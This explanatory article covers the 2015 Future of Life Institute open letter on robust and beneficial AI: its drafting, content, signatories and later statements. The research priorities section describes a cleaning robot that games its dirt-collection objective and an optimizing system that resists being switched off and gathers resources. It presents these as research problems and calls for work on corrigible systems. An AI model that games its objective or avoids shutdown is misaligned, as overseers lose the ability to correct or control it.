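# The 2015 Future of Life Institute open letter on robust and beneficial AI: its text, signatories and press coverage

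## What was the letter, and how did it come about?

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: An Open Letter* is a four-paragraph statement about artificial intelligence (AI) that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released in January 2015. It asked for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", meaning roughly that they do what people want and benefit society. The signatories included leading AI researchers, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. A longer paper, the research priorities document, accompanied the letter and gave examples of such research.

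FLI is a non-profit organisation that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark founded it in March 2014 with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the statistics student Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychology researcher Meia Chita-Tegmark. FLI most wanted to reach members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society of AI researchers.

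Three terms recur in the letter's history. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at most intellectual tasks. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI improves itself faster and faster. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects.

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician Irving Good, whom Tegmark quotes in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In 1965 Good imagined a machine that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under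 control". Much of the later worry is about whether that condition would be met.

### Background

AI researchers had discussed these questions well before FLI existed. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University co-chaired AAAI's Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008–09. One subgroup reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", but its members still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the published form of the research priorities document, includes this passage. The letter also cites the panel as a forerunner. Horvitz and Selman later helped organise FLI's conference, and both signed the letter.

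Public debate about the risks of advanced AI intensified greatly in 2014, when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. The book discusses how superintelligent machines might arise and why their makers might fail to control them. Daniel Dewey, a researcher at the same institute, became one of the three drafters of the research priorities document. In the Oxford Martin School's article *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015), he said he was excited to see the AI community accept the kind of research his institute had promoted, including through Bostrom's book.

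Musk made his best-known remark about AI in October 2014. According to Tegmark, Musk had spent an hour on stage at MIT talking about space exploration when a student asked him about AI. His answer included the words "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon", and most of the media reported nothing else. In December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He made the comment while welcoming smarter predictive software for the computer that produced his speech. Both men sat on FLI's scientific advisory board.

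When the letter came out, a writer for The Conversation cited these remarks and presented the letter as a response to such concerns. The chronology only partly supports this. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that FLI had spent at least six months planning the conference that produced the letter. Planning therefore began no later than about July 2014, before Musk's appearance at MIT and Hawking's interview, though the two men's comments certainly shaped how people read the letter.

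### The conference in San Juan

FLI held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from the evening of Friday 2 January to midday on Monday 5 January 2015. The event's web page, the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), lists a scientific organising committee of eleven. Most of them were prominent in mainstream AI:

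- Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of the AI company DeepMind
- Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google, who wrote the standard AI textbook together
- Horvitz and Selman, the co-chairs of the AAAI panel
- Francesca Rossi, president of the field's main international conference, and Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London
- the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and Tegmark himself

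Tallinn seems to have paid for the conference. The web page credits "funding and organizational support" jointly to him, to FLI and to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that he had also co-founded. But the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) thanks Tallinn for having "single handedly funded" the conference. Both can be true if the two organisations supplied staff and planning.

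The first morning had one review talk on each of four themes. Each theme then had a three-hour session of short talks and panel discussion. The afternoons included two free hours for informal groups on the beach.

| Session | Time | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising the economic impact of AI | Saturday, late afternoon | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne |
| Creating human-level AI: how and when? | Sunday morning | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell |
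| Intelligence explosion: science or fiction? | Sunday, late afternoon | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk |
| Law and ethics | Monday morning | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff Perkins, David Vladeck |

Superintelligence was the subject of one of the four sessions and part of another, on human-level AI. For the superintelligence session, the organisers put Selman, whose AAAI panel had doubted the whole idea, alongside Bostrom and Musk. The session's questions included whether anyone could contain a superintelligent system and what people could do now to make a good outcome more likely.

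FLI invited no journalists and applied what it called Chatham House Rules, though its version was stricter than usual. The usual rule lets participants repeat what they heard if they do not reveal who said it, but FLI promised not to share anyone's talk or statements without permission. Many speakers later agreed to post their slides. The secrecy was meant to encourage candour, which Tegmark wanted in order to move the conversation "from worrying to working", as he puts it in *Life 3.0*. He thought people who disagreed about how worried to be might still agree on research projects that could start at once. In his view, journalists had been setting researchers against one another by printing their most provocative lines without context.

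Estimates of attendance differ slightly. Popular Science reported roughly 70 researchers, when the organisers would not release a full list. Ariel Conn of FLI wrote of about 80 people in the institute's year-end newsletter, *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (2015), and the annual report gives 79. The last figure may come from the caption to the group photograph, which lists 79 names. It is probably not exact, because the participants' booklet, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), has entries for several people missing from the caption, such as the neuroscientist Christof Koch, while the writer Sam Harris is in the photograph but not in the booklet.

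Musk is on both lists. Hawking is on neither, and no account of the meeting places him in San Juan, so he almost certainly signed from elsewhere. Norvig and Horvitz are also missing from both lists, which suggests that these two members of the organising committee did not attend.

### Drafting

The research priorities document, or at least its introduction, came first. According to a footnote in the version of 23 January 2015, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted the initial version, with "major input" from János Kramár and Richard Mallah, who both worked with FLI. The footnote also lists seventeen other people thanked for feedback, including Hassabis, Horvitz, Rossi, Selman, the AAAI president Tom Dietterich, and Leslie Kaelbling of MIT. Horvitz and Kaelbling are on neither attendance list, so the drafters had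 evidently consulted people who did not attend.

The letter repeats most of the document's introduction. Its first two paragraphs match the document's almost word for word, the third is reworked to add an explicit recommendation, and the fourth is a new one-sentence summary. The document came first, according to Russell and his co-authors, who write in its later printed version that it "was the basis for an open letter". The overlap alone cannot prove this, since the surviving draft of the document dates from twelve days after the letter was published.

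Nobody seems to have recorded who cut the source text down into the letter, but it was most likely Tegmark. He led FLI and helped to draft the source text, and press accounts say he circulated the letter. The letter's page, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), still directs questions to him. Popular Science reported that Selman also contributed to both the letter and the document.

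The evidence for when the text circulated is better. One participant's entry on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) mentions the open letter "circulated at the conference", and Conn wrote that by the end of the meeting "essentially everyone had signed". FLI was describing its own success, and "essentially everyone" is a loose phrase, but together the two statements place the first round of signing between 2 and 5 January. The document kept changing afterwards. The version of 23 January carries a "last updated" line, so the earliest signatories may have seen a somewhat different attachment from later readers.

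### Publication date and authorship

Sources date the letter's publication to 11 January, 12 January or 28 October 2015. The evidence favours Sunday 11 January. FLI's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), carries that date. This is not conclusive by itself, because the page links to press coverage from the following days, so someone must have edited it later. But CSER published the full text on the same day, in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and counted over 70 signatories. The technology site CNET, which was outside the organisers' circle, also described the letter as "issued Sunday" in a story of 12 January, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015).

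Some reference works date the letter to 12 January, the Monday when much of the press picked up the story. The October date on FLI's current page for the letter is plainly wrong as a date of first publication. FLI relaunched its website that month, according to Conn, and its page about the January conference also has an October date. Both dates most likely record when staff moved old pages to the new site.

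Authorship has caused more confusion. Some reference works credit the letter to Hawking, Musk and "dozens" of AI experts. AAAI's quarterly, *AI Magazine*, reprinted the text in its winter 2015 issue, and the magazine's online citation, *Letter to the Editor*, lists ten authors: Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman, Rossi, Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, George and Scott Phoenix. These are just the first ten names on the list of signatories. An editor's note in the printed version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), presents the earliest signatories "in order and as they signed", with Musk 37th and Hawking 46th.

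Even that order is a doubtful record of who signed when. The list runs from AI researchers to entrepreneurs to academics in other fields, keeps colleagues from the same institute together, and puts Tegmark far below Hawking, so it seems to be arranged by profession and standing. The citation is therefore a cataloguing convenience, and it omits two of the three people who drafted the source text.

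The records best support the account that FLI produced the letter, probably with Tegmark in the lead, from an introduction he had drafted with Russell and Dewey. Of the ten people in the magazine's citation, Selman worked on the letter, and Dietterich, Horvitz, Rossi, Hassabis and George gave feedback on the research priorities document. There is no such evidence that Hawking or Musk helped. Neither is named in the document's acknowledgements, in the January 2015 version or in the one that *AI Magazine* published.

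## What does the letter say, and what does it leave out?

The letter's first two paragraphs describe the state of AI research, the third makes a recommendation, and the fourth sums it up in one sentence. The text on FLI's page differs only in a few commas from the one *AI Magazine* printed in winter 2015, so the wording below is what people signed.

### The four paragraphs

The drafters begin by describing AI research as the construction of "intelligent agents", systems that perceive an environment and act in it. Intelligence here means the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences, an idea the drafters relate to statistics and economics. In economics, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. For each action a, it multiplies the probability of every possible outcome s by the value of that outcome and adds up the results:

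Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

U is the utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. A machine can be intelligent in this sense without being conscious or resembling a person. The letter then attributes "remarkable successes" in six areas, including speech recognition, machine translation and autonomous vehicles, to shared theory, data and processing power. Signatories accepted a description of the field that most AI researchers in 2015 would have found ordinary.

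The letter's second paragraph describes a "virtuous cycle" that begins once AI leaves the laboratory. Even small improvements are then worth large sums, which attracts more investment in research and leads to more improvements. Signatories also accept a "broad consensus" that research is "progressing steadily" and that its effect on society will probably grow. This is more cautious than *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman's slides for the San Juan conference, where he wrote that progress "appears to be accelerating dramatically", mainly because machine perception was starting to work. The letter makes no such claim and does not forecast human-level AI.

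The letter argues that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, so tools that magnify intelligence could bring huge benefits. It calls ending disease and poverty "not unfathomable", which commits signatories only to the view that it is possible. The argument is one-sided, since wars are also products of human intelligence. The letter refers to such harms as "potential pitfalls" and gives no examples.

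The letter's third paragraph recommends "expanded research" to ensure that "increasingly capable AI systems" are robust and beneficial. Signatories agree that work on AI's benefit to society should accompany work on its capabilities. They do not ask anyone to slow the work on capabilities, which the drafters assume will continue. The recommendation has no budget or deadline and is addressed to no one in particular. It covers research in fields ranging from economics, law and philosophy to computer security and formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves correctly.

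In the one-sentence summary, signatories declare that this research is "important and timely" and that there are concrete directions to pursue "today". With the second claim, they reject the view that, even if advanced AI might cause trouble, it is pointless to study the problem before anyone knows what such systems will look like.

### "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do"

This clause follows "robust and beneficial" after a colon, so it reads as a definition of both words. In the research priorities document, Russell and colleagues use the same clause but first define "beneficial" as good for society and "robust" as meaning that the benefits are guaranteed.

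A system can be beneficial without being robust, because its benefits so far don't guarantee future ones. For example, a fleet of self-driving cars might halve road deaths even though nobody can rule out that an attacker will one day crash thousands of them at once.

Whether a system can be robust without being beneficial depends on the definition. If "robust" means that the benefits are guaranteed, every robust system is beneficial. But Russell and colleagues later write of systems that "robustly behave as intended", which is closer to the usual engineering sense. A system can behave exactly as intended and still do great harm. For example, a government's surveillance software might resist every attack and identify every dissident, as the government wants but against the dissidents' wishes.

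In the letter, "we" refers to the signatories in "We recommend" and "we believe", but to humanity in the sentence about what "we might achieve" with magnified intelligence. The "our" in "our AI systems" could refer to either group, or to the companies that build the systems.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats this question as part of the value alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems act on human intentions or values. LaCroix argues that solving it takes governance as well as engineering, and borrows a framework from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. An AI system may fail its principals because its objective is wrong or because they cannot see what it is doing. It may also serve one group of principals at the expense of others, even if it performs almost perfectly and is almost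 fully transparent. LaCroix's example is predictive policing that uses biased arrest data, where the communities most affected have the least power to correct the system.

The word "want" is just as ambiguous. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes a person's instructions from their intentions, preferences and values, which can conflict. Someone might tell an app to entertain them, intend to stop after ten minutes, and still be scrolling at two in the morning. Their clicks would suggest that they prefer to continue, though they would be better off asleep. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), systems that satisfy users' preferences can also harm society, as when the pursuit of engagement spreads misinformation online.

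A four-paragraph letter could hardly have settled these questions, and its vagueness probably made it easier to sign. The drafters called for help from lawyers and philosophers, who study questions such as whose wishes should count, but signing the letter did not commit anyone to an answer.

### "Neutral with respect to purpose"

The letter says that AI research had so far focused largely on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". In the formula above, the method for choosing an action is the same whatever U contains, just as a route-finding program works equally well for an ambulance and a getaway car. Researchers had mostly tried to improve such methods. Research on beneficial AI also has to ask what U should contain, which is why the letter calls it a "significant expansion" of the field.

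Russell later took the point further in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He argues that AI's "standard model", in which people give a machine a fixed objective, will become untenable because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly. He would rather build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he adds that such machines would respond to human values "by their very constitution". None of these ideas are in the letter, so its signatories did not endorse them by signing.

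The letter cites AAAI's 2008–09 panel as a forerunner. AAAI had asked the panel to address the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about AI's long-term future. The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), describes three subgroups. One examined long-term fears, another looked at nearer problems such as privacy, criminal uses of AI and machines that cannot explain their reasoning, and the third considered ethics and legal liability.

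The panel is a weaker precedent for concern about superintelligence. The research priorities document quotes the panel's report but replaces some of its words with an ellipsis. The omitted words extend the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion to "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems", which is the subject of the passage that contains the quotation. The document also leaves out Horvitz and Selman's next paragraph, which proposes telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". The quoted words are accurate, but the omissions make the panel look more open to the danger than it was. According to Selman's slides, the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action", and many AI researchers changed their minds over the following five years.

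### The research priorities document

Russell and colleagues divide their examples into short-term and long-term research, and the short-term part is longer. They start with economics, asking when different jobs will become automated, in what order, and which policies would help people who lose work. They point out that some groups have lived without needing to work, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of Qatar, and ask what determines whether such groups flourish. They also suspect that GDP may be a poor measure of a heavily automated economy.

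The questions about law and ethics concern liability, autonomous weapons and privacy. On liability, the drafters note that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, the manufacturers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". On weapons, they ask whether a ban would be enforceable and how to define "meaningful human control", but they take no position on a ban.

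The computer science falls into four areas, which return in the long-term part with harder problems.

| Area | Question | Short-term example | Long-term problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that the core of an operating system will not crash | Proving anything about a system that repeatedly modifies itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Giving a cleaning robot the right goal | Giving a powerful system human values |
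| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Detecting intrusions and malware | Containing a system that is itself the threat |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Passing control between a car and its driver | Switching off a system that has reasons to prevent this |

The difference between verification and validity is the most important one for understanding the letter. A verification proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even if the proof is correct, the system can still behave badly, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement.

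Russell and colleagues illustrate a wrong requirement with a robot vacuum cleaner, an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Its goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own dirt container. If it earns one point per gram and the floor has 100 grams of dirt, a robot that cleans the floor and stops earns 100 points. A robot that collects the same dirt ten times, dumping it back on the floor each time in between, earns 1,000. The robot works as specified, and a proof that it maximises dirt collected would be correct, but the goal should have been a clean floor.

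Changing the goal solves this case but not the general problem. A robot whose only goal is a clean floor might achieve it by keeping the children out of the room. Russell and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a specification right, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to check it against.

The long-term part covers research on systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. This research is worth doing if there is a non-negligible chance that someone will build them. Self-modifying systems are hard to verify because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that a powerful, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. An AI that relies on formal proofs therefore has no obvious way to certify a successor that reasons as it does. Human values are also hard to specify. Even encoding the law literally is beyond current techniques, and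 it would work badly because legislators expect people to apply the law flexibly.

The problem of control arises because a system that chooses the best actions for a task will tend to avoid being stopped, including by people who want to switch it off, since it cannot finish the task once it is off. It may also gather resources, which are useful for almost any goal. Russell and colleagues call for research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction.

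Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion come last in the document. Its strongest language is a quotation from *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), the plan for a study at Stanford University. Horvitz raises the concern that people could lose control of superintelligences and that "such powerful systems would threaten humanity", then asks whether such outcomes are possible.

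In January 2015, Russell and colleagues closed with the hope that AI would remain robust, beneficial and "aligned with human interests". The version published in *AI Magazine* later that year adds a passage to the ending in which they "vigorously contest" the description of their agenda as "anti-AI".

### The home-insurance argument

Russell and colleagues tell readers who doubt that AI will surpass people that a non-negligible chance is enough to justify modest spending on research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. Few researchers, they write, would say with great confidence that the chance is negligible, because confident experts have been wrong before. Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

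The historical evidence is selective, because experts have also expected too much. Horvitz and Selman reported in 2009 that AI researchers found their own field's progress somewhat disappointing. The chance is still more than negligible, which is enough for the argument.

The fire insurance analogy has two gaps. First, a fire is itself a loss, but success in building advanced AI is not, so the argument also needs the premise that success might lead to disaster. If the chance of success is 10% and the chance of disaster after success is also 10%, the risk to insure against is 1%. Second, insurance pays out after a fire, whereas safety research is supposed to prevent the disaster. Like a sprinkler system, the research is worth funding only if it works.

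*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) includes both missing pieces in an economic model. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. The model's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, even if future generations are given no weight.

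But Jones also finds conditions in which the best amount is zero. This happens, approximately, when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years until the danger arrives. WTP is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, as a multiple of a year's GDP per head. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, WTP falls to 0.06, the product falls to 0.3, and society should spend nothing. By the same approximation, spending becomes worthwhile when the risk exceeds about a third of one per cent.

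Jones ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Most people would not call a 0.1% chance of extinction negligible, so the drafters' test is too weak. But Jones's formula makes the first million dollars of research barely more effective than the next billion. In a neglected field the first projects could be far more valuable, which would favour the modest investment the drafters had in mind.

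In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk of something like human extinction was 5%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which describes the survey's methods. That is five times Jones's baseline, but it reflects opinions about something nobody can measure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that a 1% risk would justify giving up at least 10% of consumption every year. That figure assumes the sacrifice removes the risk entirely, so it doesn't account for whether the research works. Growiec and Prettner put actual spending on AI safety at close to 0% of GDP, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

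The drafters' argument holds if advanced AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe and research could make one less likely. People who accept both premises should probably want much more than a "modest investment". A critic would do better to dispute one of these premises than to argue that advanced AI is improbable.

### Words the letter does not contain

The letter's four paragraphs do not contain the words "risk", "danger", "safety", "superintelligence", "extinction", "regulation" or "pause". Its strongest word of caution is "pitfalls". "Control" appears only in "control theory", an engineering discipline, and "security" only in "computer security".

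The attached document does contain some of these words. "Safety" is common, usually in passages about vehicles and other critical systems. Russell and colleagues use "risk" when they discuss privacy, cyberattacks and public policy, and they discuss superintelligence at the end of the long-term part. "Dangerous" occurs once, in the quotation from Horvitz. They do not use "regulation", but they mention a proposed Federal Robotics Commission, national standards for machine ethics and a possible ban on autonomous weapons. Neither "extinction" nor "pause" appears in the main text, and nothing in it suggests halting AI research.

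The drafters clearly had worries that they left out of the letter, but it is less clear how far the signatories shared them. Signatories agreed that the research priorities document "gives many examples" of useful research, but they could do so while thinking some of the examples fanciful. The printed version of that document describes the signatures as being "in support of the research priorities outlined here", which is a stronger claim than the letter supports.

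### Later statements

Three later statements show how little the 2015 letter asked for. The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, followed in May with the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in 2025.

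| Statement | Request | Harms named |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, January 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | "Pitfalls" |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, with a government moratorium if laboratories do not agree quickly | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control of civilisation |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Extinction |
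| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support | None in the statement; its introduction lists harms from economic obsolescence to extinction |

The requests did not grow steadily stronger. The extinction statement names the worst possible harm but proposes no measure against it, so it asks for about as little as the 2015 letter. The pause letter is narrower than its title suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explain that the proposal did not cover all AI research or products already on the market. The pause letter also repeats the 2015 request within a long list that includes new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for "technical AI safety research".

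## Who signed it, and what did a signature mean?

FLI first gathered signatures at and around the San Juan conference, so the letter came out with a list of well-known supporters. It then let anyone sign through a form on its website, according to the University of Georgia's *AI Newsletter* (2015).

### Counting the signatures

The earliest counts of signatories, from CSER and The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015), are a day apart. CIO's undated *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* gives a much larger figure. That article must date from the following few days, because the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015) reports that the number was larger still by 18 January.

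Two more counts come from issues dated winter 2015, but the University of Georgia published its newsletter early in the year, while *AI Magazine*'s issue came out at the end. FLI's page for the letter shows two totals, one in a counter and one in an older sentence that nobody has updated.

| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2015 | Over 70 | CSER |
| 12 January 2015 | More than 150 | The Register |
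| Between 12 and 18 January 2015 | More than 1,000 | CIO |
| 18 January 2015 | More than 4,000 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| Early 2015 | Over 6,000 | University of Georgia |
| Late 2015 | Nearly 7,000 | *AI Magazine* |
| Probably 2016 | Over 8,000 | FLI's page for the letter |
| September 2026 | 11,251 | FLI's page for the letter |

The letter passed 4,000 signatures within a week, while the press was covering it, and gained fewer than 3,000 more during the rest of the year. Most people who signed online had probably heard about it in the news. Online signatories included self-described artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals as well as computer scientists, so the total is a poor guide to expert opinion.

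The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now says it verifies signatories' email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a vetting team review every name it publishes. It says it marks a signature as "verified" only after contacting the person directly or finding a public declaration that they signed. This description is undated, but it appears beside a link to a letter from June 2025. Nothing shows that FLI made the same checks in 2015, when it was a volunteer organisation less than a year old.

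The checks may have lowered some totals. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that FLI's 2023 pause letter had over 50,000 signatures within two months, but FLI's site later showed 31,810, most likely because FLI left out names that failed its checks. If FLI also removed such names from the 2015 list, more than 11,251 people may have filled in the form.

### The prominent names

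FLI's page lists 86 "prominent signatories". They fall roughly into five groups:

- Leaders of the academic field, including the textbook authors Russell and Norvig, the AAAI president Dietterich and three former presidents, Horvitz, Tom Mitchell and Alan Mackworth
- Company researchers, such as DeepMind's founders Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever of Google
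- University researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Leslie Kaelbling of MIT
- Researchers on the risks of advanced AI, including Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley
- Public figures, such as Hawking, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak

These 86 signatories were not a representative sample of the field. FLI chose whom to approach, and there is no public record of who declined. Thirteen worked for Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, and ten came from two small institutes, MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. None gave an affiliation in Asia. Hawking, Musk, Shanahan and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden also had ties to the organisers, as advisers to CSER, which had helped to support the conference. The list shows that some of the most senior people in AI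 supported the letter, but not what proportion of AI researchers did.

*AI Magazine* printed 112 names, and the first 85 match the first 85 on FLI's page, in the same order. The 86th name on that page, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, is missing from the magazine, so FLI probably added him later.

The early counts are another reason to doubt that the magazine's list is in order of signing. Tegmark is 100th, but CSER named him as a signatory on 11 January, when it put the total at "over 70". His FLI co-founders Krakovna, Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark are also between 91st and 101st, though they probably signed their own institute's letter before ninety other people had.

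The order of one part of the list may still reflect when people signed. From about the 58th name to the 85th, the names are no longer grouped, and three DeepMind researchers are scattered among professors and entrepreneurs. FLI may have inserted these 28 people into a list it had already arranged. Without them, the magazine's list has 84 names, which fits CSER's count. If so, Musk's and Hawking's places on the list reflect their professions, not when they signed.

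### Why people signed

People with opposite views of superintelligence could sign the same four paragraphs. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that Tegmark wanted common ground between people who feared superintelligence and sceptics such as Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Bostrom and Etzioni both signed. Yet *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, reported that Etzioni called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex".

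Selman told Popular Science that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". He wanted to calm public fears and draw attention to nearer-term problems. For example, a mortgage company's software might break privacy law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data, or a system with a very general goal might achieve it in a way nobody anticipated. He thought a few people should study runaway AI, much as theoretical physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic cataclysm.

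Selman's doubts about an intelligence explosion came from computational complexity. For many problems, the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. If a program has to check every combination of n yes-or-no choices, it needs 2ⁿ steps, so a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time. He concluded that more resources would not automatically produce an explosion in ability. This is a good argument against an explosion driven by faster hardware alone, but it is weaker against one driven by an AI improving its own design, because that AI might find methods that avoid checking every combination.

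Other signatories took the danger much more seriously. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek, who all signed the letter, had warned in a 2014 opinion piece that dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". A leading AI researcher could therefore have signed the letter while holding either Russell's view or Selman's, and readers can't tell which from the text.

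Ryan Calo, a law professor, had given substantial input to the research priorities document, according to the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015). Heather Roff Perkins, who had spoken about autonomous weapons in San Juan, also signed the letter. Krakovna, one of the organisers, said FLI wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people".

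Musk's reason for signing is not certain. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that he signed because "AI safety is important" and because he wanted to support research on keeping AI beneficial. But Popular Science quoted almost the same words about beneficial research from his 15 January announcement that he was donating $10 million to FLI. The Campaign may have taken his reasons for donating as his reasons for signing. They could easily have been the same, since the donation paid for the kind of research the letter recommended.

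How much a signature reveals about someone's fears depends on how willing people without those fears were to sign. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 researchers feared a catastrophe from superintelligence, and that 80% of them would sign the 2015 letter if asked, compared with 60% of the others. If all 1,000 were asked, 160 worried researchers and 480 unworried ones would sign. Worried researchers would then make up 25% of signatories, only slightly more than their 20% share of all researchers.

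The 2023 extinction statement would separate the worried researchers from the others far better. If 80% of the worried researchers signed it but only 5% of the others, 160 of the 200 signatories would be worried. These figures are invented, but they show why a mild statement can attract impressive names without revealing much about what its signatories fear.

A small survey from early 2015 supports the idea that many people wanted the research without expecting a catastrophe. The University of Georgia's AI institute emailed its students, staff, alumni and associates, and a little over 70 replied. Of these, 66% thought research on AI's possible negative effects on society was worth funding, while 32% expected AI to threaten human existence at some point. So at least 34% supported the research without expecting such a threat. Among the 11 current and former faculty members, seven supported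 the research and nine expected no existential threat, so at least five held both views. The institute called the survey unscientific, and respondents were not asked whether they had signed the letter.

No one seems to have done a comparable survey of the 2015 signatories, but Struckman and Kupiec, as part of a course at MIT, surveyed people who had signed the pause letter. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all of the early signatories from MIT. They sent 143 emails in all, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. Many wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. One person had not read the whole text. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who had also signed the 2015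 letter, said he "disagreed with almost every line" of the pause letter.

About a quarter of those contacted took part, and all of them had signed, so the survey cannot show how common these motives were. It shows that people sign statements they partly reject when they like the general direction. This probably happened less in 2015, because the letter contained so little to reject. The larger gap in 2015 was between the letter's modest text and its signatories' private views, which ranged from alarm to near indifference.

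### What signatories did later

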